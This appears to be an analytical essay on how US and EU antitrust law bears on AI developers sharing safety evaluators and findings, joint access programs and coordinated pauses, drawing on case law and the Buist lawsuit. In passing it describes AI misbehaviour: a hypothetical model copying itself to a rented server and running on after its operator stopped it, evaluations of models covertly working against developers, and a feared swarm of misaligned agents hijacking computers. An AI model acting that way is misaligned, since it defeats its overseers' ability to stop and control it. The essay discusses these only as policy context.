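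On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The agreements have different terms, which are described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

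| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within the access that OpenAI agrees to |
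| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks, without payment. It cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

Safety researchers have criticized these terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access." But one researcher told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

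Some of the same limits reduce the antitrust risk. If Transluce publishes nothing about internal-only models, OpenAI's competitors cannot use its report to guess what OpenAI will release next, but they also cannot learn much from it about preventing failures in such models.

METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a developer may hold back. It assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which would interest any competitor trying to predict Anthropic's next release. The report states its main conclusions freely but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the removed information "could accelerate other AI developers." Separate contracts therefore give the public a check on each developer while little information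 passes between developers. A clearinghouse meant to spread lessons would still need a channel like the incident reports.

The contracts must also be separate in substance. Felstead discusses a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which several developers sign individual agreements with one "mutual auditor" and agree to pause if any of their models fails. If each developer signs because it expects the others to sign, the auditor becomes the hub of a hub-and-spoke agreement.

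### When one evaluator serves several rivals

METR says it now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and has run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It probably knows more about unreleased models across the industry than any single developer does. This knowledge helps it recognize failures it has seen elsewhere, but a careless remark from one of its employees could reveal several competitors' plans to a developer.

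METR has detailed rules against leaking confidential information about AI models. In February 2026, it described six levels of confidentiality, the highest of which restricts knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers working on it (METR 2026). They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda," even when both people in the conversation know which company developed it. Only those researchers can see the model's outputs. The rules also cover less obvious leaks, such as calendar entries on meeting-room screens and bets on prediction markets. Denying that METR has access to a particular model also counts as a leak, because it would narrow down which companies' models METR does have.

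Under one rule that bears closely on the antitrust problem, employees may compare two developers' models on a particular kind of task if public information supports the comparison, but they should not casually say that no developer has a model close to being able to do a certain task. A market leader that heard this from someone who had seen the unreleased models would learn that no challenger was about to appear, and could safely delay its own launch or keep its prices up.

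An evaluator's employees can carry what they learn from one developer to another, even if the evaluator uses codenames. An employee who has studied Anthropic's monitoring system and later examines OpenAI's may recommend a fix that Anthropic invented. This is good for safety and usually harmless to competition, but the same employee could pass on a training method or a schedule. The evaluator could keep separate teams for competing clients and make people wait before moving between them, though a small nonprofit may not have enough specialists to staff five separate teams. OpenAI's arrangements include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

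A shared evaluator is also an attractive target for thieves, and a successful break-in could expose several developers' secrets at once. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in August. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses.

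Finally, the evaluator depends on its clients for access, so they can influence it without any agreement among themselves. METR let the four companies in its early 2026 exercise withdraw silently before they approved the use of their information. It acknowledged that its need for good relationships affected how hard it resisted redactions. It also said it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Avoiding comparisons probably makes competitors more willing to take part, but it also deprives customers of the information that would do most to make developers compete on safety.

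## Who may join and who sees the results

A developer that never receives the clearinghouse's results may lose more than a customer would by being unable to compare scores. If the model clearinghouse's warnings prevent one serious failure in a hundred, a sixth developer outside it would lose little by not receiving them. If they prevent half, a bank choosing a supplier has good reason to ask whether each one receives the warnings, and the sixth developer may lose the sale even if its model is better.

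If a developer sued over being turned away, the members would defend the clearinghouse by showing how much its warnings improve their products. The developer could use the same evidence to show how much its exclusion hurt. Admitting everyone also carries a risk, because each new recipient could leak the details of an attack.

### Railway terminals, news reports and office supplies

In the early twentieth century, no railroad could practically enter St. Louis without using the Terminal Railroad Association's facilities. Several railroads jointly owned the association, which had bought nearly every terminal facility serving the city. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the Supreme Court considered how much the owners controlled, how they had gained that control and how they used it. It did not object to sharing terminals as such.

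The Court found the combination unlawful but let the owners keep it if they admitted other railroads as joint owners on reasonable terms and opened the terminals to any railroad that didn't want a share. The decree, in a copy from the U.S. Department of Justice, put such users on "as nearly an equal plane as may be" with the owners in cost and service. If the owners refused, the Court would break up the combination.

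The Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that pooled their news and kept it from nonmembers. If an applicant competed with no member, the board could admit it for free. An applicant that competed with a member needed that member's consent. Without that consent, it had to win a majority vote of the membership and pay a tenth of everything the cooperative had collected from the applicant's competitors since 1900.

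In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held these by-laws unlawful. It said the Sherman Act forbids independent businesses to join in a plan "bound to reduce their competitor's opportunity to buy or sell." Newspapers could buy news from other agencies, but the Court did not require proof that they needed AP's news to survive. The decree still allowed AP to choose among applicants. But it stopped members from setting conditions for their own competitors' admission, and it required the by-laws to state that an applicant's effect on competition with members would not be considered.

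*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery & Printing Co.* (1985) involved much lower stakes. About 100 office-supply retailers bought their stock through a cooperative. In 1978 they expelled one of them, Pacific, without giving it notice, a reason or a hearing. Pacific could still buy at the same price as members, but it lost its share of the profits the cooperative paid out each year. That share was about $10,000 in Pacific's last year as a member, when Pacific's sales were about $7.6 million.

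An appeals court held the expulsion unlawful per se because Pacific had received no hearing. The Supreme Court reversed. In the boycotts it had held unlawful per se, the members had generally cut a competitor off from something it needed, often dominated the market, and had no plausible argument that the exclusion made the market work better. A boycott did not need all of these features to be unlawful per se. But Pacific would have to prove harm under the rule of reason unless it could show that the cooperative had market power or "exclusive access to an element essential to effective competition."

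The Court also held that whether a boycott or expulsion is lawful does not depend on whether there was a hearing. The clearinghouse should still give written reasons. The minutes of the cooperative's directors did not clearly show why they had expelled Pacific, so the two sides were still arguing over the motive years later.

Procedure matters more when a statute gives a private body power to police its industry. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to a nonmember broker and refused to explain why. The Supreme Court accepted that securities law protected some self-regulation from antitrust liability, but only if the exchange acted fairly. If Congress gave an AI clearinghouse similar powers, applicants might gain a right to a hearing that ordinary antitrust law does not give them.

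### The airlines' lawsuits over Apollo and Sabre

United and American ran their reservation systems separately, so the airlines that sued them over access relied mainly on Section 2, the Sherman Act's ban on monopolization. The plaintiffs argued that each system was an essential facility, something competitors need and cannot reasonably duplicate, and that its owner therefore had to give them reasonable access. United and American listed their competitors, so the dispute was about the terms, including a fee that American set at $1.75 per booking.

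The plaintiffs had good evidence that Sabre was hard to avoid. More than 90 percent of the travel agents who used it had no other system, and American typically tied them to five-year contracts. Judge Edward Rafeedie, of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, nonetheless rejected the essential-facility claim in 1988. He accepted that American's conduct might restrain trade, but Section 2 required a danger that American would monopolize air travel, and the airline had never had more than 14 percent of that market. The St. Louis railroads had controlled the only practical way into a city, while airlines could also reach passengers through Apollo and other systems.

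The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that ruling in *Alaska Airlines v. United Airlines* (1991). *Antitrust Law—Berkey Photo and Alaska Airlines* (Puhala, 1994) explains that, in the court's reasoning, the smaller airlines could have withdrawn from either system and survived, so neither owner had the power to eliminate them. They kept paying because $1.75 was little compared with losing a fare of $300 or $400. In a short history of the airlines' joint project, the court attributed its collapse in 1976 to "insufficient funding," not antitrust law.

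Section 2 therefore did not require the two owners to treat their rivals equally. The CAB's 1984 rules on fees and display bias came much closer to requiring that. When Judge Richard Posner upheld the display rule in 1985, he wrote that an airline might depend "for an essential facility on what may be its principal competitors." But he was deciding whether the Board had acted within its powers, and the Board could forbid harmful practices before they became serious enough to violate the Sherman Act.

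Since then, the Supreme Court has made it harder to force a single company to help its competitors. One of the best precedents for plaintiffs seeking such help was a 1985 decision against a ski company that had stopped selling a joint lift ticket with a smaller rival. Collins (2014), in teaching materials for Yale Law School, notes that the Court described that decision in 2004 as "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2.

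The model clearinghouse couldn't rely on these rulings. Five competitors would run it together, so Section 1 would apply, and Section 1 does not require a threat of monopoly. In *Essential Facilities* (1999), Lipsky and Sidak think the doctrine fits best when many competitors already share a facility and an applicant wants the same terms, because a judge can then copy those terms instead of inventing a price. On that view, an airline shut out of the planned joint system would have had a better case than the airlines that sued over Apollo and Sabre, especially if the joint system had been the only one.

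### Project Glasswing

The distinction between one company's choice and a group's choice also matters in a recent AI dispute. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave early access to about 50 organizations through a program it described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike.

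Singh, in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the 'AI Avengers'* (2026), argues that the program could violate Section 1. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser while competing browser makers could not, and CrowdStrike would gain an advantage over smaller security firms that Anthropic left out. Singh also objects that Anthropic never explained how it decided which companies ran critical infrastructure, and warns that the partners' shared practices could become standards that keep other companies out.

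Anthropic's terms support part of this criticism. Anthropic gave the partners access to find and fix flaws in their important systems, and committed up to $100 million in free usage. The partners were to share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able," which is the kind of exchange among competitors that Section 1 covers. Anthropic also promised a public report within 90 days, so outsiders would get some of the lessons, but later than the partners.

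The group boycott claim is weaker. Anthropic says it chose the participants itself. A supplier that decides alone which customers to serve falls under Section 2, as American did with Sabre. If CrowdStrike or Google had insisted that Anthropic keep a competitor out, the arrangement would look more like the Associated Press. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this work. If the partners controlled that body's admissions, Singh's argument would be much stronger.

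Anthropic responds to demands for wider access by saying that the same skill helps both defenders and attackers find flaws. In June, it said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need safeguards against misuse that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. The U.S. government was apparently even more cautious. According to the newsletter *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in April that the White House opposed a plan to expand the group to about 120 organizations.

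That reply explains why Anthropic limited the number of participants, but not why it chose these ones. When it added about 150 organizations in June, it gave a clearer reason for choosing them, based on how much damage an attack on each organization's software could do. Anthropic estimated that for most participants, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible measure of danger, but it favors large companies, because a small browser maker doesn't have 100 million users.

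Outsiders did get some of the benefit. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many video programs rely on. Once the maintainers fixed these flaws, everyone who used the software could install the fixes. But a fix Google made to its own code would not help a competitor with different code.

In October 2026 Anthropic began moving the participants into a larger program with published admission rules, the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Individuals can apply for its basic level, and Anthropic aims to decide those applications in two days. A small testing firm without the usual industry credentials can qualify for the middle level with other evidence, including two certified testers and recent client work. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. These rules address much of Singh's complaint about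 unexplained criteria, though the original partners had a head start of about six months.

Anthropic still has a commercial interest in how it sets its access rules. Its own security scanner runs on the newest Mythos model, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, while a security company cannot yet apply to sell a product that lets customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI has a similar access program, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the power these programs give both companies over defenders. A firm that one company rejects can try the other, much as an airline could turn to a second reservation system. If the two companies agreed on whom to reject, they would remove that alternative and bring their decisions under Section 1.

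### Three applicants to the model clearinghouse

Suppose three developers apply to join the five members: a small startup, a publisher of open-weight models, and a foreign developer that the members want to exclude on security grounds. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model. For each applicant, one membership rule would probably survive an antitrust challenge and another would probably fail.

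| Applicant | Likely to survive | Likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Small startup | Any developer may join if it meets published security requirements and pays a fee in proportion to its revenue | Every member pays the same fee, and a majority of existing members must approve each newcomer |
| Open-weight publisher | Every recipient must keep attack details confidential until a set date | No member may publish its models' weights |
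| Foreign developer | An independent reviewer applies one security test to all applicants and follows US export law | Members may reject any foreign developer that they consider a risk |

An equal fee may be unfair to small members. If six members split a $30 million budget equally, each pays $5 million. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a member with $10 billion in annual revenue, but 25 percent for a startup with $20 million. At the larger member's rate, the startup would pay $10,000. The vote is worse than the fee because it lets competitors decide whether to admit a competitor, as the newspapers did.

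In the hypothetical market, the five members make all the sales, so the startup could easily show market power. It would still need to show that it could not get equivalent warnings elsewhere. If the members had rejected it because it stored confidential reports on unprotected laptops, they would have a plausible justification, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason.

The clearinghouse could also weaken the startup's claim by sending it urgent warnings without making it a member, as the St. Louis decree let railroads use the terminals without owning them. It could charge for the warnings and require incident reports in return, so that membership would still be worth paying for. If the startup received each warning on the same day as the members and missed only a vote on the budget, it would have lost little, like Pacific, but it could have a serious case if the warnings came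 three months late.

The members' concern about open weights justifies a confidentiality rule that controls when and how a publisher discloses an attack, but not a ban on publishing weights. A publisher cannot recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded, users can remove the safeguards, and publishing a fix may show attackers how to exploit older copies. A ban would force the publisher to give up its way of doing business, and would protect the members from a competitor that gives away what they sell.

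Excluding the publisher could also make the public less safe. The publisher needs warnings before release more than the others do, because it can't correct a model after release. Excluding it wouldn't stop the release either. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its V4-Pro model in April 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, and no American access program could limit who downloaded them.

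The foreign developer is the hardest of the three to judge. If US law forbids sending it certain technical information, each member has to obey whatever the others want, so the exclusion is not really the members' decision. If the law allows sharing, the members might still have good evidence that a foreign government could force the developer to hand over details of unpatched flaws. A court would probably accept that reason if the clearinghouse checked every applicant, including American ones, for the same risk.

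A rule that lets the members reject any foreign developer they distrust would be much harder to defend. They could use it to exclude a low-priced competitor while admitting a more expensive one from the same country. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for the highest level of its verification program, and the clearinghouse could also ask an agency to assess the risk. The agency's informal support would be useful evidence, but it would not exempt the members from Section 1. If a rejected developer sells to American customers, the clearinghouse could still warn it of a flaw without disclosing the attack method, because those customers may be using a model with the same flaw.

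## Agreeing to delay or withhold a model because of shared findings

When developers decide separately how to respond to a warning from the clearinghouse, a buyer who dislikes one company's caution can go to another. An agreement among the members to hold their models back removes that option. Shared reports, tests and admission rules may weaken competition as a side effect, but a joint delay deliberately limits what the members sell or how fast they improve it.

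### Two responses to the same report

Suppose the clearinghouse reports on March 1 that one member's model, A, copied itself to a rented server during a test and kept working after its operator had stopped it. All five members plan to launch new models in April, so each repeats the test independently.

| Member | Result of its own test | What it decides alone | What it does under a joint agreement |
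|---|---|---|---|
| A | Copies itself in 20 of 100 trials | Retrains the model and launches in June | Launches on September 1 |
| B | Copies itself in 8 of 100 trials | Launches in April without long unattended tasks | Launches on September 1 |
| C | Copies itself in 1 of 100 trials | Launches in April with a monitor that blocks copying | Launches on September 1 |
| D | Never copies itself | Launches in April as planned | Launches on September 1 |
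| E | Test unfinished | Waits two weeks for the result | Launches on September 1 |

Under the agreement, D's customers wait about five months for a model in which nobody has found the fault. A company that only wants help answering letters also loses access to B's restricted version, which would have met its needs. The joint delay might still be the wiser choice, because D's clean result could mean that its test was too easy, but a court applying Section 1 doesn't decide which response is wiser.

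Nor does it forbid the outcome itself. The case would depend on whether the five had promised each other to wait.

### How a court infers an agreement

Companies seldom write such promises down, so plaintiffs usually rely on circumstantial evidence, and parallel behavior alone is not enough. In *Twombly*, customers of the regional telephone companies alleged that the companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. None had seriously tried to enter a neighbor's territory, and the chief executive of one had told a newspaper that doing so might make money but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed before the companies had to hand over any internal documents, because each had obvious reasons of its own not to expand.

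Plaintiffs therefore need what lawyers call plus factors, facts that make an agreement more likely than independent choice. Courts look for private contact just before a sudden change in behavior, assurances between competitors, and conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. A long delay fits that last description. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if its leading rivals also did so "in a verifiable manner." If the company later paused at the same time as those rivals, a plaintiff would quote that statement as evidence of an agreement.

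To reach a jury, the plaintiff needs evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the companies acted independently (*Matsushita v. Zenith*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1986). In the example, five companies with different test results would be unlikely to choose the same date, September 1, independently, and D would have particular trouble explaining why it waited at all.

The clearinghouse gives its members an opportunity to agree, but this is weak evidence that they did, since every trade association provides the same opportunity. Each member could protect itself by recording its decision and reasons before learning what the others intend. If D's records from March 4 show that its engineers distrusted the test and wanted five more months, its delay looks independent. D would lose most of that protection if its chief executive wrote to the other members on March 10, "we'll hold if the rest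 of you will."

An offer that nobody accepts is not an agreement, but it can still lead to an antitrust case. In 1982 Robert Crandall, who had promoted the airlines' joint reservation study, telephoned the president of Braniff, a competing airline, told him to raise his fares by 20 percent, and promised to raise American's the next morning. Braniff's president refused, and he had taped the call. Without an agreement, the Justice Department could not use Section 1, so it sued for attempted monopolization under Section 2, and an appeals court allowed the case to proceed. In 2006 the FTC used its own statute against unfair methods of competition to pursue Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts that had proposed a truce in a price war during a public call with stock analysts.

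### The engineers who said competition was dangerous

If a court finds that the developers made an agreement, they will want to argue that safety justified it. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the main obstacle to that argument.

The society had about 69,000 members. Its code of ethics, as amended in 1964, forbade them to give prospective clients any price information that would let the clients compare engineers by cost. A client was supposed to choose an engineer by reputation and then negotiate a fee. If they couldn't agree, the client could drop that engineer and negotiate with another.

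The government sued in 1972. The society admitted the ban but said it protected the public. Engineering fees made up only about 5 percent of construction costs, and the society argued that clients who tried to save on them would get hurried designs and unsafe structures. The trial judge made no finding on whether that was true because he thought the answer was legally irrelevant.

The Supreme Court agreed with him, and all eight justices who took part found a violation. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that courts applying the rule of reason consider whether a restraint promotes or suppresses competition, and cannot accept a defense that "competition itself is unreasonable." The Court called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had already decided that competition leads to better goods and services as well as lower prices, and an industry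 that wants an exception has to persuade Congress. The Court refused to make an exception for dangerous products because so many products are potentially dangerous that the exception would effectively repeal the statute.

The Court also upheld an order that barred the society from publishing the opinion that competitive bidding was unethical. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented on that point alone. An association can ordinarily state its opinion, as the ophthalmologists did, but if it has already organized an unlawful restraint, a court may bar it from even recommending that restraint. If the clearinghouse had organized an unlawful pause, a court could similarly limit its later recommendations.

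### Arguments for treating an AI delay differently

The engineers kept prices from their clients without changing the service, whereas developers who hold a model back to repair it can say that they are improving the product, which courts accept as a benefit to competition. This argument fits A's retraining well but is much weaker for D, which has nothing to repair. It also depends on the assumption that customers would not choose a faster or cheaper model with a known fault. The Supreme Court was unsympathetic to that assumption in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the case about withheld X-rays. The dentists had said that insurers would misuse the X-rays and harm patients, and the Court replied that buyers are entitled to decide what information they want.

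AI differs from dentistry in that the buyer may not be the person who gets hurt. A bank that saves money with a carelessly built model does not pay for a cyberattack on a hospital. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to a monitored pause because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. This is probably the best reason to want a pause, but the rule of reason requires a procompetitive benefit, and protecting bystanders is not one. One of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) objects to weighing that protection at all, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids the comparison and because agencies would then have to hear every other social goal that companies put forward. Another thinks the rule of reason can handle the legitimate cooperation that AI developers need now, but warns of a long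 history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications."

Later decisions have mostly followed the engineers' case. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a unanimous Supreme Court refused to give college sports special treatment because of their social value. An appeals court was more receptive to a social benefit argument in *United States v. Brown University* (1993). The Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had jointly set financial aid for students admitted to more than one of them. The court said the trial judge should have considered more seriously MIT's claim that the arrangement opened these universities to poorer students. However, the court could describe that benefit as an increase in consumer choice, which is not true of an agreement to delay a model.

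The members could instead claim that the market would not work without the agreement, as football would not work without agreed rules. They could cite *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers sell their models over the internet, so such an attack would damage their market along with everyone else's. A court would want evidence that the danger was close and that separate precautions would fail. It would also notice that the companies had been selling AI models for years without any agreement on pace.

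A narrow and temporary limit would be easier to defend. The engineers' ban applied to all projects and clients, regardless of the project's complexity or the client's experience. Suppose the five agreed only that no model would run unattended for more than an hour until it passed the copying test, and that the rule would expire after 30 days. Most customers would lose little, and a plaintiff would struggle to suggest a milder rule that worked as well. But this helps only if the court applies the rule of reason. The per se rule has no exception for short cartels, and the court that tolerated the airlines' emergency capacity cuts in 1973 did so under a statute that let the CAB approve them.

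The choice of standard could therefore decide the case. The Supreme Court applies the per se rule only to restraints that courts understand well, and no US court has ruled on an agreement among rivals to pause AI research because they feared the result. The developers would stress that novelty, and the plaintiffs would answer that an agreement among five companies not to sell until September is one of the oldest kinds of restraint. A fixed launch date for everyone would probably fall under the per se rule or quick-look review, while the 30-day limit on unattended work has a fair chance of being judged under the full rule of reason.

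Judges also have a practical reason to avoid the shortcuts, since detailed findings can help a ruling survive appeal. When the government challenged American Airlines' alliance with JetBlue, the trial judge wrote that no deep analysis was needed to see the harm. American argued on appeal that he had taken a quick look, but the appeals court upheld the decision because he had made "extensive and reasoned findings," as Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025* reports.

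### Carmakers that slowed their own pollution controls

Governments in the United States and Europe have accused carmakers of using joint technical work to hold back cleaner cars. Those cases are the closest precedents for an agreement on how quickly a technology advances.

US carmakers began joint research on exhaust in the 1950s, when Los Angeles had severe smog, and in 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution equipment without royalties. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that the companies had used the program to keep any of them from getting ahead, by agreeing to announce discoveries only together and to install new equipment only on a common date. Free sharing of patents made this easier, since a company that invented a better device could not keep it from the others.

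The complaint alleged that the carmakers could have fitted a device that recycles engine fumes to cars nationwide for the 1962 model year, and that at least some were willing, but that they agreed to wait until 1963. It also alleged that in 1964 they agreed to try to put off exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices made by other manufacturers, and the carmakers then managed to equip their 1966 models.

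The companies settled the case later in 1969 without admitting anything, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. They accepted a ban on agreements to delay pollution equipment, limits on exchanging confidential technical information, and a duty to license their patents. Farmers whose crops the smog had damaged also sued, but an appeals court held in 1973 that they could not recover antitrust damages, because their losses were outside the market in which the carmakers had allegedly restrained competition.

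The European Commission's case concerned diesel cars made by BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which sprayed a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger AdBlue tank or more frequent refills. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on the size of these tanks, how far a car should travel between refills, and the expected average consumption of AdBlue. Each could then be confident that the others would not clean their exhaust much better than the law required.

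In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel purely for limiting technical development, which the EU treaty mentions by name, without any price fixing or division of customers. It reduced the fines somewhat because the case was new. It also told the companies that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including agreeing on a standard shape for the tank's filler opening.

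Both cases support the view that competitors can break antitrust law by agreeing on how quickly to improve a product. Neither is a US judgment, and in both the companies agreed to do less to protect the public. An AI pause would instead hold back a model's abilities so that its safeguards could catch up. A court might well find that difference appealing, but under *Professional Engineers* a good purpose does not make an unreasonable restraint lawful.

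The clearinghouse's members could end up doing much the same thing as the carmakers. Suppose B develops a monitor that prevents copying but makes its model 15 percent slower. The other members ask B to wait until June, when they will all have monitors and nobody will lose customers over the slower speed. B's customers would then go without the monitor for months because B's competitors weren't ready, though the members might describe the delay as an orderly introduction of a safety standard.

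### Felstead on the design of a pause

Felstead argues that a pause by one company would accomplish little because the others would carry on. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every developer to stop training its most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Each would have needed to be confident that its rivals would stop too.

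The legal risk depends on how the companies obtain that confidence. Felstead bases the analysis on Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model, and the others pause similar models when they hear of the failure. Everyone resumes once the models meet specified safety thresholds.

- If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk.
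- If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still takes another company's model off the market.
- If they sign a formal agreement to pause, a court might condemn it per se as a plain limit on output.

Commitment, notice to the other participants, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause hold. Felstead points out that a plaintiff would use these same features to prove the agreement and its terms. If the pause agreement were written, the plaintiff would not have to infer either.

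The model clearinghouse's power to recommend a delay falls between these designs. If the board sends out the March test results with advice to wait, and each member chooses whether to follow it, the advice resembles the ophthalmologists' opinion. If the board also collects and circulates the members' new launch dates, it starts acting as a hub. Members would lose some assurance if the board didn't share those dates, but each could still publish its own decision after making it.

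Felstead worries that the threat of lawsuits would deter a company's lawyers from approving a pause, though he does not predict that every pause would lose in court. He does not want a general antitrust exemption. If Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a defined threshold, most of the problem would disappear, because complying with a legal requirement does not count as a conspiracy.

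### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Three months after Felstead's article, consumers sued over something much looser than a signed pause. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly and proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would unilaterally admit outside evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress." Third, governments would coordinate with each other.

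Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and that the government might need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day Lehane confirmed the talks with Anthropic and Google.

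The lawsuit followed on September 18 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the four plaintiffs live in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They ask for triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement. They say they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an exemption.

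According to Stan, the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It alleges that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." It cites no internal emails or confidential witnesses. It also does not allege that the companies invented their safety concerns, and under *Professional Engineers* it does not have to.

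The plaintiffs can at least point to a motive. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." A company that slowed down alone would lose some of that advantage, which helps explain why rivals might want an agreement. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, an analysis written by ChatGPT-5.6 and published by Hetzscholdt (2026), adds that the complaint alleges a working group of competitors had operated since July. If that is right, the plaintiffs have alleged private contact as well as public statements, which is more than the *Twombly* plaintiffs had.

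The quoted statements are more ambiguous than the complaint suggests. After welcoming a federal framework of consistent safety requirements, Altman said OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence." That work could mean better testing as easily as slower development. Lehane confirmed that the companies were talking about safety but did not say they had agreed on a pace. The complaint also treats the discussion of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. But cautious companies also ask for legal clarity about lawful plans. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and he named no date, speed or model that the others could have accepted.

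A lawsuit over airline baggage fees suggests how such a case can go. In October 2008 AirTran's chief executive told stock analysts that his airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but had held off because Delta, its main competitor in Atlanta, did not charge. Delta announced a fee about two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers sued, and the judge let the case go forward. After the two sides had spent years collecting evidence, the airlines won without a trial, partly because Delta had its own reasons for the fee. It had just merged with Northwest, which already charged one. The *Buist* plaintiffs could likewise obtain the companies' internal messages and still lose.

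Harm may be even harder to prove than agreement. The plaintiffs say their subscriptions are worth less because the models will improve more slowly. They sued six days after the essay, so they could hardly show a loss by then. To calculate one, they would have to estimate how good the models would otherwise have become. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month and an expert persuades the jury that slower progress made each subscription worth 1 percent less for six months. The loss would be $24 million, which antitrust law would triple to an award of $72 million. Any one defendant could have to pay all of it, with no right under antitrust law to make the others contribute. To get an injunction, the plaintiffs would need to show only a threatened loss.

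SpaceXAI has an additional defense, because Lehane named only Anthropic and Google as the companies OpenAI had been talking to. Musk's public approval of an essay is weak evidence that his company promised to slow down.

In a related suit, ChatGPT subscribers accused Microsoft of harming OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computers. A California federal judge refused to send their claims to private arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim early in the case, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The case concerned a supplier's contract, so it offers little guidance on whether competitors conspired.

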